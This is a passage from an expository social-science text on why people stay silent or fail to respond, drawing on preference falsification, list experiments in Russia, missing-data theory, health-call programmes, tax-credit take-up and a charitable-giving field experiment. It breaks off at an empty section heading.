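A small average effect doesn't mean that fear of isolation is rare or weak. The same correlation could arise if a few people were thoroughly intimidated and most were indifferent to what others think, or if everyone were slightly cautious. Nor does the correlation show that fear is the reason for silence. Someone who feels outnumbered may keep quiet because arguing seems pointless, or out of politeness. Speaking up may even lead people to perceive more agreement, since those who talk a lot about their opinions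 give their friends more chances to agree. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, used a three-wave survey about unemployment and found that people's willingness to speak changed along with the climate of opinion they perceived, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence for a spiral than a single survey can give, but it still doesn't separate fear from futility or politeness.

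### Hiding dissent behind assent

People who are afraid may also say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public, through words or actions, that differs from one's private preference. Václav Havel, writing in communist Czechoslovakia, gave the example of a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window because he could get into trouble if he didn't. Someone who measured support for the regime by counting slogans would include the greengrocer.

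In Kuran's model, people know that their own voice will not decide who governs, so they weigh only what speaking does for them personally. Write *x* for a person's private preference, from 0 for someone wholly on the government's side to 1 for someone wholly on the opposition's. Write *S* for the share of the population they expect to back the opposition openly. They join the opposition in public if:

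*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is the reward, less any punishment, for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the same for siding with the government. Each increases with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When *S* is near 0, even someone who detests the government may find it safer to cheer for it. As *S* rises, it reaches a threshold at which they switch sides. This threshold is lower for people who dislike the government more.

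Suppose six neighbours will join a protest once 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others have joined. The first neighbour protests alone, because nobody is willing to be second. Then one of the two neighbours who needed two others has a bad day at a government office and becomes willing to join just one. That neighbour joins, which brings out the next, and soon all six are protesting. On another street, one neighbour protests and the other five are content and would never join, but until the bad day the two streets look the same.

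The same thing happens in Kuran's diagrams of whole societies. In one, a fifth of the population wholly favours the opposition in private, yet nobody supports it in public. If people came to believe that slightly more than 15 per cent were publicly backing it, everyone would end up doing so. In another, the government has the same unanimous public support, but no rumour about the opposition's strength, however exaggerated, could start a revolution.

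Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even in December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the account to the revolutions of 1989. East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, including one another, about the chances of an uprising. In early 1990, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and about three quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. The protests' growth also fits the theory. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the crowd of thousands that gathered in Leipzig on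 9 October 1989.

Still, a sudden rush to the opposition doesn't prove that the people who joined had secretly opposed the government. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, people care only about rewards and punishments, and they desert a failing government even if they find the revolutionaries abhorrent. Kuran points out in reply that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk, even after he had fallen. This is good evidence that convictions matter to some people, but it doesn't show what the people who switched believed. Asking them afterwards may not help, because people who joined late have a reason to claim they had long hated the old regime.

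Knowing everyone's private preferences might not have been enough to predict the revolutions either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in which groups of 100 people come from the same population. The groups have nearly identical average thresholds for joining a protest, but small differences in who is in each group make protests stall at very different sizes.

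### Asking how many instead of which

To detect preference falsification while a government is still in power, researchers must let people answer without revealing their individual views. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) used one such method, the list experiment, in Russia. In January 2015, 86 per cent of people there told interviewers that they supported Vladimir Putin's activities.

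The researchers randomly divided respondents into two groups. Interviewers showed one group the names of three politicians and the other group the same three names plus Putin's. Respondents said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. The first group averaged 1.11 and the second 1.92. Because the groups differed only by chance, the extra 0.81 must come from adding Putin's name, which suggests that 81 per cent supported him. The five-point gap between this estimate and the result of the direct question was not statistically significant. Other versions of the experiment, including one that listed past leaders such as Stalin, gave gaps of up to nine points.

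The method can mislead in both directions. Someone who sees all four names and answers "none" has revealed that they don't support Putin, so a frightened opponent may say "one". In January, between 33 and 37 per cent of those who saw Putin's name answered "one", depending on the list. If all of them were frightened opponents, true support was below 50 per cent. But that assumption is extreme, because it means nobody in Russia supported only Putin out of the four.

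People may also undercount when a list is longer, which makes the added politician look less popular than he is. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation. They tested for it by adding Fidel Castro to a list of foreign leaders, assuming Russians had no reason to lie about him. Castro's support was 60 per cent when interviewers asked directly and 51 per cent by the list. There was no such gap with a list of personal characteristics, where about 28 per cent of respondents were over 55 by either method. The undercounting therefore seems particular to politicians, and it was large enough to explain the whole gap for Putin.

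In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report further rounds from a more repressive period. They added tests with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin, and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the government had just arrested. Where the table gives a range, the researchers used more than one list.

| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
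|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

In 2021 and 2022, the list estimates of support for Putin were about 20 points lower than the share of Russians who said directly that they supported him. The gap was similar for Castro, who had been dead for years and whom Russians had little reason to pretend to support, so Putin's gap alone doesn't show that a fifth of Russians were pretending. If the lists undercount support for both men equally, the difference between their gaps measures falsification. That difference is roughly zero in 2015 and 2021 and seven points in 2022, but each list estimate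 has a margin of error of about nine points. Another kind of list in 2022, which replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", gave a slightly larger gap for Castro than for Putin.

Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. This seems the better reading, but it implies that some Russians were hiding their views after all. If lists make politicians look less popular than they are, Navalny must have had more support than the 22 per cent who admitted to it. Undercounting may also vary from one politician to the next, in which case these lists can't establish anyone's popularity.

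At best, a list experiment can estimate how many answers in a population are insincere, but it can't identify which individuals are insincere, or whether they fear the police or merely want to fit in. It also misses people who declined to be interviewed, about half of those the pollsters approached. And sincere support can depend on what people think others believe. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) varied what they told Russian respondents about Putin's popularity. Support for him moved with the information, and combining this design with lists suggested that the change was genuine. Comparing two groups that both answer lists largely avoids the problem of undercounting, which should affect both alike. A person who praises a popular leader may therefore be unafraid and sincere, but influenced by what they think others believe.

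### Grievances nobody voices

Frye and colleagues noted in 2015 that pro-Kremlin media may have shaped even sincere support for Putin. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether power can produce agreement in this way, and about how anyone could tell.

The dispute grew out of Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl judged who had power by who got their way when residents disagreed over issues such as redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz objected that power also keeps disagreements from becoming public. Their silent professor never raises an issue, so someone studying only decisions would not notice that anyone had lost.

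Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, replied that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and researchers need a reason to treat one of them as suppressed. He would accept evidence that a significant number of residents wanted something and didn't get it, especially if they had openly pursued it. He thought an outsider's opinion of what residents ought to want was not enough, because a researcher who relied on it could dismiss anyone who disagreed as a victim of false consciousness, and no evidence could count against the theory.

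In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz agreed that researchers must find actual grievances, although people may express them only in private. In their view, if a careful search finds none, researchers should presume that people agree with the way things are.

Steven Lukes thought this conceded too much. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective use of power is to stop people from forming grievances, by shaping what they know and want. A search for hidden complaints would then find nothing. He proposed looking instead for evidence of what people would want if nobody had power over them, by comparing similar places or watching what happens when control weakens. One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary,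 where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962, although the company had done little openly to prevent a law. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. A critic can answer that Gary's residents may have cared more about their jobs, which depended on a single company.

John Gaventa used history to address the same problem in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of an Appalachian valley where a British-owned company held most of the land. The residents were poor but rarely protested. Gaventa traced their silence back through decades in which companies and local officials had defeated earlier challenges, and argued that people had learned from repeated defeat to expect nothing and eventually stopped asking. When new community organisations gave them the chance in the early 1970s, some residents challenged the company, including over the low taxes it paid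 on its land. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two cities, because the people who had been silent voiced the grievance themselves.

Polsby was right to demand evidence of what residents want, because without it researchers could find oppression wherever they looked. But requiring people to pursue their wishes openly goes too far, because it would exclude the professor, who has a real grievance and has told nobody. A confidential interview or a secret ballot could reveal such a grievance and would answer most of Polsby's objection.

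Lukes's claim is harder to test, even when control weakens. If the residents of Gary had begun to complain about smoke as soon as U.S. Steel lost its influence, they might always have resented the smoke but been afraid to say so. They might have realised only then that it was harming them. Or they might have started to care more about clean air around the same time as everyone else. Only the second explanation involves the kind of power Lukes had in mind, and distinguishing it from the others would require evidence of what residents believed and wanted before the company lost its influence.

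### Motives for silence at work

Organisational researchers can ask people more directly about their silence. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) distinguishes three motives for withholding ideas or concerns. Resigned employees believe that speaking would change nothing. Defensive employees fear the consequences for themselves. Considerate employees want to protect a colleague or the organisation, for example by keeping a confidence. Knoll and van Dick later added opportunistic silence, in which employees withhold information to gain an advantage or avoid extra work.

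Each motive for silence calls for a different response. A manager could win over employees who think speaking up is futile by acting on the next few suggestions, but this would do little for employees who expect punishment. They need protection from reprisals, which would not help someone who is keeping a friend's secret. In that case, more openness may not be desirable.

All of these motives seem to be common. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. The most common reason, given by 30 per cent, was fear of being labelled or viewed negatively. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, just over a fifth feared retaliation, and a fifth worried about harming someone else. The sample was small, so the order of these reasons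 could easily differ elsewhere.

Interviews and questionnaires of this kind can distinguish motives that attendance records and minutes cannot, provided that people know their own reasons and report them honestly. But they cannot always isolate a single motive. An employee who is afraid and also thinks that speaking is futile would stay silent even if one of these obstacles disappeared. Van Dyne and colleagues also define silence as deliberately withholding something, which excludes employees who have nothing to say. Most of the silence recorded in a survey that uses this definition can therefore be defensive, even if most quiet people at a meeting are uninterested.

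They suggest that observers misread silence more often than speech because silence gives them less evidence. A manager may think a silent team is content when it is afraid. Speech can also mislead. In Kim and Boggust, a junior employee endorses a strategy out of fear.

### Messages typed and not posted

In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer counted a draft as self-censored if a user typed at least five characters into a post or comment box but did not share the text within ten minutes. To protect privacy, they recorded only that a user had entered text, not what it said. By this measure, users withheld 33 per cent of the posts they began and 13 per cent of the comments.

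The rule counts someone who left a draft to answer the door as self-censoring, and Das and Kramer accept that such false positives probably inflate their figures. It also misses anyone who thought of a post and decided against it before typing. The researchers didn't see the text, so they couldn't distinguish a political opinion from a remark about lunch.

Das and Kramer looked at who withheld the most for clues to motive. They expected users with more diverse friends to hold back more, because people may fear criticism from friends who disagree with them. But users with more politically mixed friends held back slightly less. Users whose friends fell into many separate circles held back more, perhaps because a post that suits one circle may embarrass them in front of another. Users also withheld 38 per cent of their posts to groups, compared with 25 per cent of those on a friend's timeline,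 even though a group's members are a known audience. Das and Kramer suspect that people doubted whether their posts were relevant enough. These patterns don't look much like fear of being outnumbered, but they are only correlations. For example, cautious people may offend less and so make friends in more circles.

Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues (2013), in *The Post that Wasn't*, asked 18 Facebook users to send a text message whenever they thought of posting something and decided not to. After a week, the researchers interviewed them about why they had held back 122 of these items. The most common reason, given for about a third of the items, was that the post didn't fit how the person wanted to appear. The other reasons were avoiding an argument, not wanting to offend, worrying that the post was boring, and inconvenience, each given for roughly a fifth of the items. Avoiding an argument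 was a reason for slightly over half of the political items. One participant held back a link about young Black Republicans to avoid controversy, while another abandoned "Kicking ass and taking names!!! Happy Monday!!!" because it wasn't very creative.

The diary records thoughts that people never typed, and it distinguishes fear of conflict from boredom and inconvenience, which counting drafts can't do. But Sleeper and colleagues chose people who often held back, and one of them supplied 24 of the items. About a third of the participants said that taking part had made them more aware of what they did and didn't post. Participants also probably didn't report their most embarrassing thoughts.

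Participants said they would probably have shared 60 of the 122 items if they could have chosen exactly who saw them. The audience was an obstacle for those items, and better privacy controls might have led to more posts. Participants would probably not have shared the other 62 even with a perfectly chosen audience.

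## Non-response: refusal, distrust and lack of access

Non-response is the failure to answer a request, such as a survey, a single question, a phone call or an offer of money. Whoever made the request usually has a record of whom they tried to reach and how often, but the record seldom includes the reason for the non-response. Someone who doesn't return a questionnaire may object to it, be unable to read it, or never have received it.

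The political scientists Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman gave a similar list in 1995 to explain why many Americans take no part in politics: they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. Those who can't may lack time, money or skills such as speaking at a meeting. Those who don't want to may find politics dull or pointless. The rest might take part if somebody invited them. The same reasons apply to unanswered requests. A woman whose husband has taken the phone to work can't answer it, and a woman who distrusts the caller doesn't want to. A woman whose letter went to an old address hasn't been asked, even if the sender's records show that she was.

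### Three kinds of missing answers

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what makes an answer more or less likely to be missing. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they approve of the government, and 700 answer. Of those, 420 (60 per cent) approve. The pollster also knows the ages of all 1,000 people from a register.

- Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a missing answer has nothing to do with age or opinion, for instance because the post office lost 300 forms. The 60 per cent is then a fair estimate for everyone.
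- Answers are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the pollster has observed. Younger people might answer less often, but among people of the same age, those who approve and those who disapprove are equally likely to answer.
- Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the unseen answer itself, even among people of the same age. Those who disapprove might keep quiet more often.

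If answers are missing at random, the pollster can correct for age. Say half of the 1,000 are under 40, and 250 of the younger people and 450 of the older ones answer. Of those who answer, 42 per cent of the younger people and 70 per cent of the older ones approve. Applying those rates to all 500 people in each group gives 210 + 350 = 560 who approve, or 56 per cent overall. The uncorrected figure was too high because older people were more likely both to answer and to approve.

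The reason people don't answer a poll doesn't determine which of Rubin's categories of missing data their answers fall into. People may refuse because they distrust pollsters, but if that distrust is unrelated to their view of the government, their answers are still missing at random. Lack of access can leave answers missing not at random, for example if people who share a phone are poorer and less happy with the government than others of their age, and the pollster doesn't know their income.

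Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the data can't show whether answers are missing at random or not at random. Among the 500 younger people, the pollster sees 105 who approve, 145 who disapprove and 250 who don't answer. Perhaps half of each camp answers, so 210 approve in all. Or perhaps only 150 approve and 70 per cent of them answer, while 350 disapprove and about 41 per cent of them answer. Both models predict the pollster's counts exactly, but the first puts approval among the young at 42 per cent and the second at 30 per cent.

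The general proof divides a model of incomplete data into two parts. The first gives the probabilities of what the researcher sees, which is who answers which questions and what they say. The second gives the probabilities of the unseen answers. Molenberghs and colleagues keep the first part and replace the second, so that people who didn't answer have the same spread of opinions as other people who match them on everything observed. In the new model, answers are missing at random by construction, and only one such model can be built from the original. It fits the data exactly as well as the original because only the part about unseen answers changed.

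Researchers sometimes report a statistical test that favours one kind of missing data over the other, but the test compares models within a family they chose, and the data can't show that the true model belongs to that family.

Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia was a rare chance to check estimates of missing survey answers, at least in total. A month before the vote, a government survey asked 2,074 Slovenians whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. The authorities had decided to count staying at home as a vote against, so the survey needed to estimate the share who both favoured independence and would turn out. Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 92.8 per cent. Models that treated their answers as missing at random gave 88 or 89 per cent, while a set of nine models, most of which let the chance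 of a missing answer depend on the answer itself, gave estimates from 74 to 89 per cent. In the vote, the figure was 88.5 per cent.

Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for initially assuming that answers are missing at random. The assumption worked well here, but one success is weak evidence about other surveys, and some people may have changed their minds during the month. The result also doesn't show why people said "don't know". Those who later voted for independence may have been undecided at the time, or they may have been wary of giving their view in a government survey.

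### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski proposed first working out what the data imply without assuming anything about the missing answers. In the pollster's survey, 420 people said that they approve. Approval in the whole group is therefore between 42 per cent, if none of the 300 who did not answer approve, and 72 per cent, if all of them do. The data alone cannot narrow this range.

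The range is 30 points wide because 30 per cent of people didn't answer. It would be just as wide with 100,000 people instead of 1,000 if the same share didn't answer. Molenberghs and other colleagues had earlier applied the same reasoning to Slovenia. Counting every "don't know" as a no gave 69.4 per cent, and counting every one as a yes gave 90.4. Leaving these people out gave 92.8 per cent, which is above the highest figure possible for the whole sample.

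Any narrower range needs an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Suppose the pollster's records show that interviewers never reached 200 of the 300 and that the other 100 refused.

| Assumption about the 300 people | Approval among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 42–72% |
| They approve no more often than those who answered | 42–60% |
| They think like those who answered | 60% |
| They think like those of their own age who answered | 56% |
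| The 200 not reached think like those who answered, and the 100 who refused may think anything | 54–64% |
| The 200 not reached think like those who answered, and the 100 who refused all disapprove | 54% |

The last two rows show how a claim about reasons can narrow the range. If interviewers missed 200 people only because they were out, and being out has nothing to do with politics, 120 of them should approve, bringing total approvals to 540 before counting the refusals. If people refused because they were afraid to criticise the government, none of the refusals add to that total. But the survey supports neither claim. People who are often out may be younger or work longer hours, and some people refuse because they are about to eat dinner.

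A pollster who reports 54 per cent may therefore be right, but most of the figure's precision comes from a theory about why people didn't answer. Manski's method shows how much the theory contributes.

### Unanswered questions about the government

People who agree to an interview can still decline to answer particular questions, which survey researchers call item non-response. The political scientists Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex used it to look for self-censorship in the World Values Survey, which has interviewed more than 400,000 people in almost 100 countries. They reasoned that frightened people would say "don't know" unusually often when an interviewer asked about the government.

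Shen and Truex calculated the average non-response rate for three questions on confidence in the government, democracy and human rights. They then subtracted the average rate for three harmless questions, on trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television, which should correct for people who skip questions of every kind. The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, and a few countries accounted for most of that gap. China scored high in 2001, 2007 and 2012, while Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe showed little sign of self-censorship. Shen and Truex concluded that fewer people may be feigning support for authoritarian governments than scholars of preference falsification tend to assume.

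A high score can have causes other than fear. In China, scores were higher among women, older people, the less educated and people registered as rural residents. Shen and Truex suggest that people on the margins of society censor themselves more. But these groups may also have had less chance to form a view on how democratic their country is, which is a harder question than how satisfied they are with their own life. The main cross-country results hardly changed when Shen and Truex used twenty harmless questions instead of three, but this counts against the second explanation only if some of the twenty are as hard to answer as the question about democracy.

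*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports a web survey in China with four list experiments, the method Frye and colleagues used in Russia. It finds that self-censorship distorted all four measures of regime support. List experiments may make governments look less popular than they are, as they did with Fidel Castro, so some of this distortion may come from the method.

A low score is even harder to interpret, because "don't know" may itself sound like criticism. Everyone in an authoritarian country knows which answer the government wants. A later critique of the index turns this into a model in which each person balances the discomfort of lying against the danger of displeasing the government. Put the possible answers on a scale from 1, the harshest criticism, to 5, the warmest support, with "don't know" in the middle at 3. Someone whose honest answer is 1 will choose a weighted average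 of 1 and 5:

- If honesty matters three times as much as safety, the answer is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2, which is mild criticism.
- If the two matter equally, the answer is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, or "don't know".
- If safety matters three times as much, the answer is (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 4, which is mild support.

As fear grows, this person first stops criticising and then stops saying "don't know". In a simulation of 2,000 countries with the same mix of opinions, the index first rose with repression and then fell. One harshly repressive country had the same score as a democracy, although about 42 per cent of its people were critical of the government and none of them said so.

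The real survey contains cases that fit this model. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 2 per cent of people declined to say how much confidence they had in the government, and fewer than 3 per cent said they lacked confidence in it. Such near-unanimity is hard to believe, though propaganda may have persuaded some Uzbeks. In Pakistan in 2001, many people didn't answer, but more than half of respondents said they had little or no confidence. The model depends on people expecting trouble for saying "don't know". If a government punishes only open criticism, people can still safely decline to answer, and the index would work better.

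### Missed health calls

Most of the field evidence on missed health calls concerns women who can't answer. In *Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women*, a study in Punjab, India, 27 of 102 women had no phone of their own. All 27 could use someone else's, but 11 did so less than once a week. When the phone belonged to a husband who worked away from home, the woman couldn't use it for most of the day. One woman had managed to take only the programme's first call, on a neighbour's phone.

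A woman's access to text messages may depend on whether the phone's owner is interested in them. *Assessing the challenges to women’s access and implementation of text messages* looked at a Tanzanian programme that sent health advice by text. Of the 81 women without a phone, 78 per cent needed permission to use one. Nearly half heard the messages several times a week because the phone's owner passed them on, but a fifth had come across them only once or twice. About 12 per cent of the men said they never or only occasionally opened the texts. If a husband owns the phone and doesn't want to read the texts, his wife can't read them either, so a programme might do better to win him over than to send more messages.

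A person can also miss a call partly because they are unable to answer and partly because they are unwilling. *Mobile-Based Nutrition Counseling and Unconditional Cash Transfers* describes a pilot project in Bangladesh in which women named housework as a major reason for missing calls. Most of them found ways to work around it. One kept herself free at about eight on Monday and Wednesday mornings, when the calls came, and another asked her mother to make sure she never missed one. A woman with as much housework but less interest in the advice might not have made such arrangements, and both housework and indifference would then have contributed to the missed call.

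The averages in the trial of call times for India's Kilkari programme hide large differences between women. Dasgupta and colleagues report that during the two weeks when the timing differed, about two fifths of the women answered every call and about 7 per cent answered none. The trial also left out women who had dropped out of the programme before those two weeks, so it provides the least evidence about the women who were hardest to reach.

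The programme's own rules can change why someone doesn't respond. Kilkari can drop a woman who listens to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks in a row. If her husband had the phone, she at first missed the calls because she couldn't answer them, and later because the programme had stopped calling. Anyone who then compared the remaining subscribers with the original list might think she had lost interest.

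Published contact rates can look contradictory because they measure different things. Kilkari fails to reach nearly a quarter of women, yet *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports a trial in which 95 per cent of the 2,695 numbers in the group that received calls had at least one answered call. One answered call during the programme is a much easier standard to meet, and someone other than the woman may have answered it.

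There is much less evidence about distrust, partly because women who screen their calls are also hard to interview. Researchers could learn more by having a person call instead of a machine. Martinson, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agent Simulation for Maternal Health Interventions*, used language models to predict how women would respond to such a change. In a real trial, a live caller might win over some women who distrust recordings but would do little for a woman whose phone is at her husband's workplace. Even a large improvement would not clearly point to distrust, because people may also find a live conversation more interesting.

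### Unclaimed tax credits

Unclaimed money is harder to explain. The earned income tax credit tops up the wages of low earners in the United States, but about a quarter of those entitled to it don't claim it. They typically forgo $1,096, or about 33 days' income. They may not know about the credit, may find the forms too confusing, or may be ashamed to claim.

For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority, the IRS, to separate these explanations. They sent a second reminder, with a form and a stamped envelope, to 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return for 2009, appeared to be entitled to the credit, and had neither claimed it nor responded to the first reminder. They varied the contents at random, so that each version addressed a different reason for not claiming. The basic version,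 a short letter with a short form, led 23 per cent to claim.

| Change to the basic mailing | Reason it bears on | Effect on claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, denser letter | Complexity | −6 |
| Extra questions on the form | Complexity | −4 |
| Possible amount in the headline | Not knowing what is on offer | +8 |
| Flyer explaining the credit | Not knowing the rules | −4 |
| Time needed to fill in the form | Expected effort | −1 |
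| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | Fear of an audit | 0 |
| "Good news" on the envelope | Not opening the letter | −1 |
| Statement that the refund may reward hours of work | Private shame | −1 |
| Statement that four in five people claim | Fear of others' disapproval | −4 |

Only the first four changes and the last had effects that chance could not easily explain. People responded strongly to how simple the letter was and to whether it mentioned an amount. Among people with children or other dependants, a headline figure of $3,043 raised claims by 13 points, but figures above $5,000 raised them by only about 4 to 6. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that people who saw a very large sum thought they would already have heard of it if they were entitled to it. The flyer may have backfired because it gave people more to read. In a separate online survey of 2,800 people, people who saw the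 flyer rated the material as more complex and expected a smaller benefit.

The version with both the longer letter and the longer form closely resembled the reminder that these people had ignored a few months earlier, yet 14 per cent of those who received it claimed the money. Those who claimed are very unlikely to have been refusing it on principle the first time. They had probably overlooked the first letter, forgotten it or not believed that it applied to them.

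The evidence against shame is weaker. The two messages about it failed to raise claims, either because few people were ashamed or because many were and one sentence in a letter didn't help. The online survey supports the first explanation, since fewer than 4 per cent of people disagreed with the statement that they respect anyone who claims the credit. But someone can respect others for claiming and still feel embarrassed to do it. The result for the promise of no penalties is just as hard to interpret. People in the survey put the chance of an audit at 23 per cent on average, when it was about 2 per cent, so fear of an audit could have been common and the promise may not have reassured anyone.

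The experiment also reached only people the IRS could contact. Nearly two thirds of those who don't claim the credit don't file a tax return, so the agency sends them no reminder. The IRS also excluded 7,096 Californians who hadn't responded to the first reminder, partly because it had the wrong address. The agency's count of non-responses to that first letter would include people who never saw it, and who might be helped by a correct address but not by a clearer letter.

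### Records and follow-up

Survey organisations usually log each attempt to reach someone and note whether the person refused, wasn't there, or couldn't take part because of illness or language. These records separate some of the people who don't want to answer from some of those who can't, and they produced the split between 200 and 100 in the pollster's table. But the categories describe only what the interviewer saw, so someone who sees the interviewer coming and pretends to be out is recorded as not at home.

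The timing of failed calls can also help distinguish lack of access from distrust, since sharing a phone should matter more at some hours than at others, while distrust should matter at all hours. But a woman with her own phone and a job would show the same daily pattern as one who shares, so the log should also record who owns the phone. *mMitra*, another Indian health-call programme, collects this. According to *Missed calls, Automated Calls and Health Support* (2020), its database links some 70 million calls to 329,489 women and includes the phone's owner and the woman's preferred time of day, both noted when she registered. If missed calls were concentrated among women who had given a relative's number, that would point towards lack of access. However, the study kept only the longest call for each message, which is sensible for measuring how much of the advice people heard but discards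 the failed attempts that could help explain why they missed the rest.

Researchers can also ask respondents who they think commissioned the survey. Tannenberg (2017), in *The Autocratic Trust Bias*, used answers from more than 80,000 people in 36 African countries to test whether those who believed the government had commissioned the survey answered sensitive questions differently. Such a difference is more direct evidence of fear than a count of "don't knows", although people who believe the government is involved may also differ from others in their politics.

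A pollster can learn most by going back to some of the people who didn't answer. Suppose the pollster picks 100 of the 300 at random and tries much harder to reach them, with evening visits and a small payment. Eighty now answer, and 40 of those approve. Approval among the 100 is between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the 20 who still don't answer. If the same holds for all 300, between 120 and 180 of them approve, and approval in the whole group is between 54 and 60 per cent. The pollster has narrowed the range from 30 points to 6 without assuming anything about motives, although following up only 100 people adds some sampling uncertainty.

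Researchers can use the follow-up to ask people why they didn't answer the first time, but they may miss the people least likely to respond again. Bhargava and Manoli backed up their experiment with the online survey and another of 1,139 clients at free tax clinics, and both pointed to confusion and low awareness. But neither survey covered the more than 27,000 people who had ignored two letters about their own money. Persistence can also change the answers. Someone who refused out of fear of the government may be more afraid when the interviewer comes back, and may say they approve of it.

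## Experiments that tell motives apart by changing the situation

Researchers can also learn about motives without asking people. They find a change in the situation that people would respond to differently depending on which of two motives they had, make that change for a randomly chosen group, and compare that group with the rest. If the groups are large, chance is unlikely to put many more generous or frightened people in one of them, so a clear difference in behaviour can be attributed to the change. Cao and colleagues proved that observing one person in two environments can reveal preferences that can't be identified from one environment alone. A randomised experiment instead compares two similar groups, as Bhargava and Manoli did with their letters about tax credits.

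Most changes to a situation would not show which motive people have. Suppose a charity wants to know whether its donors are generous or merely dislike saying no. Sending friendlier fundraisers to half the houses would probably raise donations from both kinds of people. The charity needs a change that generous people would welcome and reluctant people would use to avoid being asked.

### A flyer on the doorknob

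DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used such a change in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-known local children's hospital, and others for a hurricane research centre in another state. The researchers randomly assigned streets to three kinds of visit. At 3,166 households, the fundraiser knocked without notice. Another 3,432 received a flyer the day before, giving the hour of the visit. The other 1,070 received a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and fundraisers didn't knock if it was ticked.

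Someone who enjoys giving to the hospital should try to be at home at the right hour, or send money if they can't be, and has no reason to tick the box. Someone who gives only because refusing is unpleasant should avoid the door, especially if ticking the box is enough, and has no reason to post a cheque. People who intend to refuse will avoid the door for the same reason, so the number of people who answer can fall by more than the number of gifts.

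| Outcome (rate without a flyer) | If donors are generous | If donors dislike refusing | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door (41%) | Rises equally with both flyers | Falls, most with the box | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Giving at the door (6.3%) | Rises equally with both flyers | Falls, most with the box | −0.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Giving by post or online (0%) | Some people do | Nobody does | One gift across all three groups | One gift across all three groups |

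The figures for opening the door fit a dislike of refusing. The simple flyer left giving almost unchanged, which neither motive predicts on its own. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that both motives affected giving, and that the flyer brought about as many generous people to the door as it kept reluctant donors away. The box cut giving by nearly a third, almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less. This also fits a dislike of refusing, because a small gift is enough to avoid saying no.

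The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on answering the door. Only about 55 of the households that received the box gave anything. In the raw figures, giving to the hospital was higher with the box (7.9 per cent) than without a flyer (6.8 per cent). But the researchers didn't use the box in July and August, so the raw figures mix its effect with differences between dates and fundraisers. When they compared visits by the same fundraiser on the same day, the box reduced giving to both charities by about 2 percentage points. The fall is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only when the two charities are combined. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* (2016), the researchers registered the experiment only in November 2016, so the entry can't show whether they had planned in advance to divide the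 gifts at $10.

One result goes against their model. If people who would refuse stay away, those who still open the door should be more likely to give. This was true with the simple flyer but not with the box, although the discrepancy could be due to chance.

### The cost of saying no

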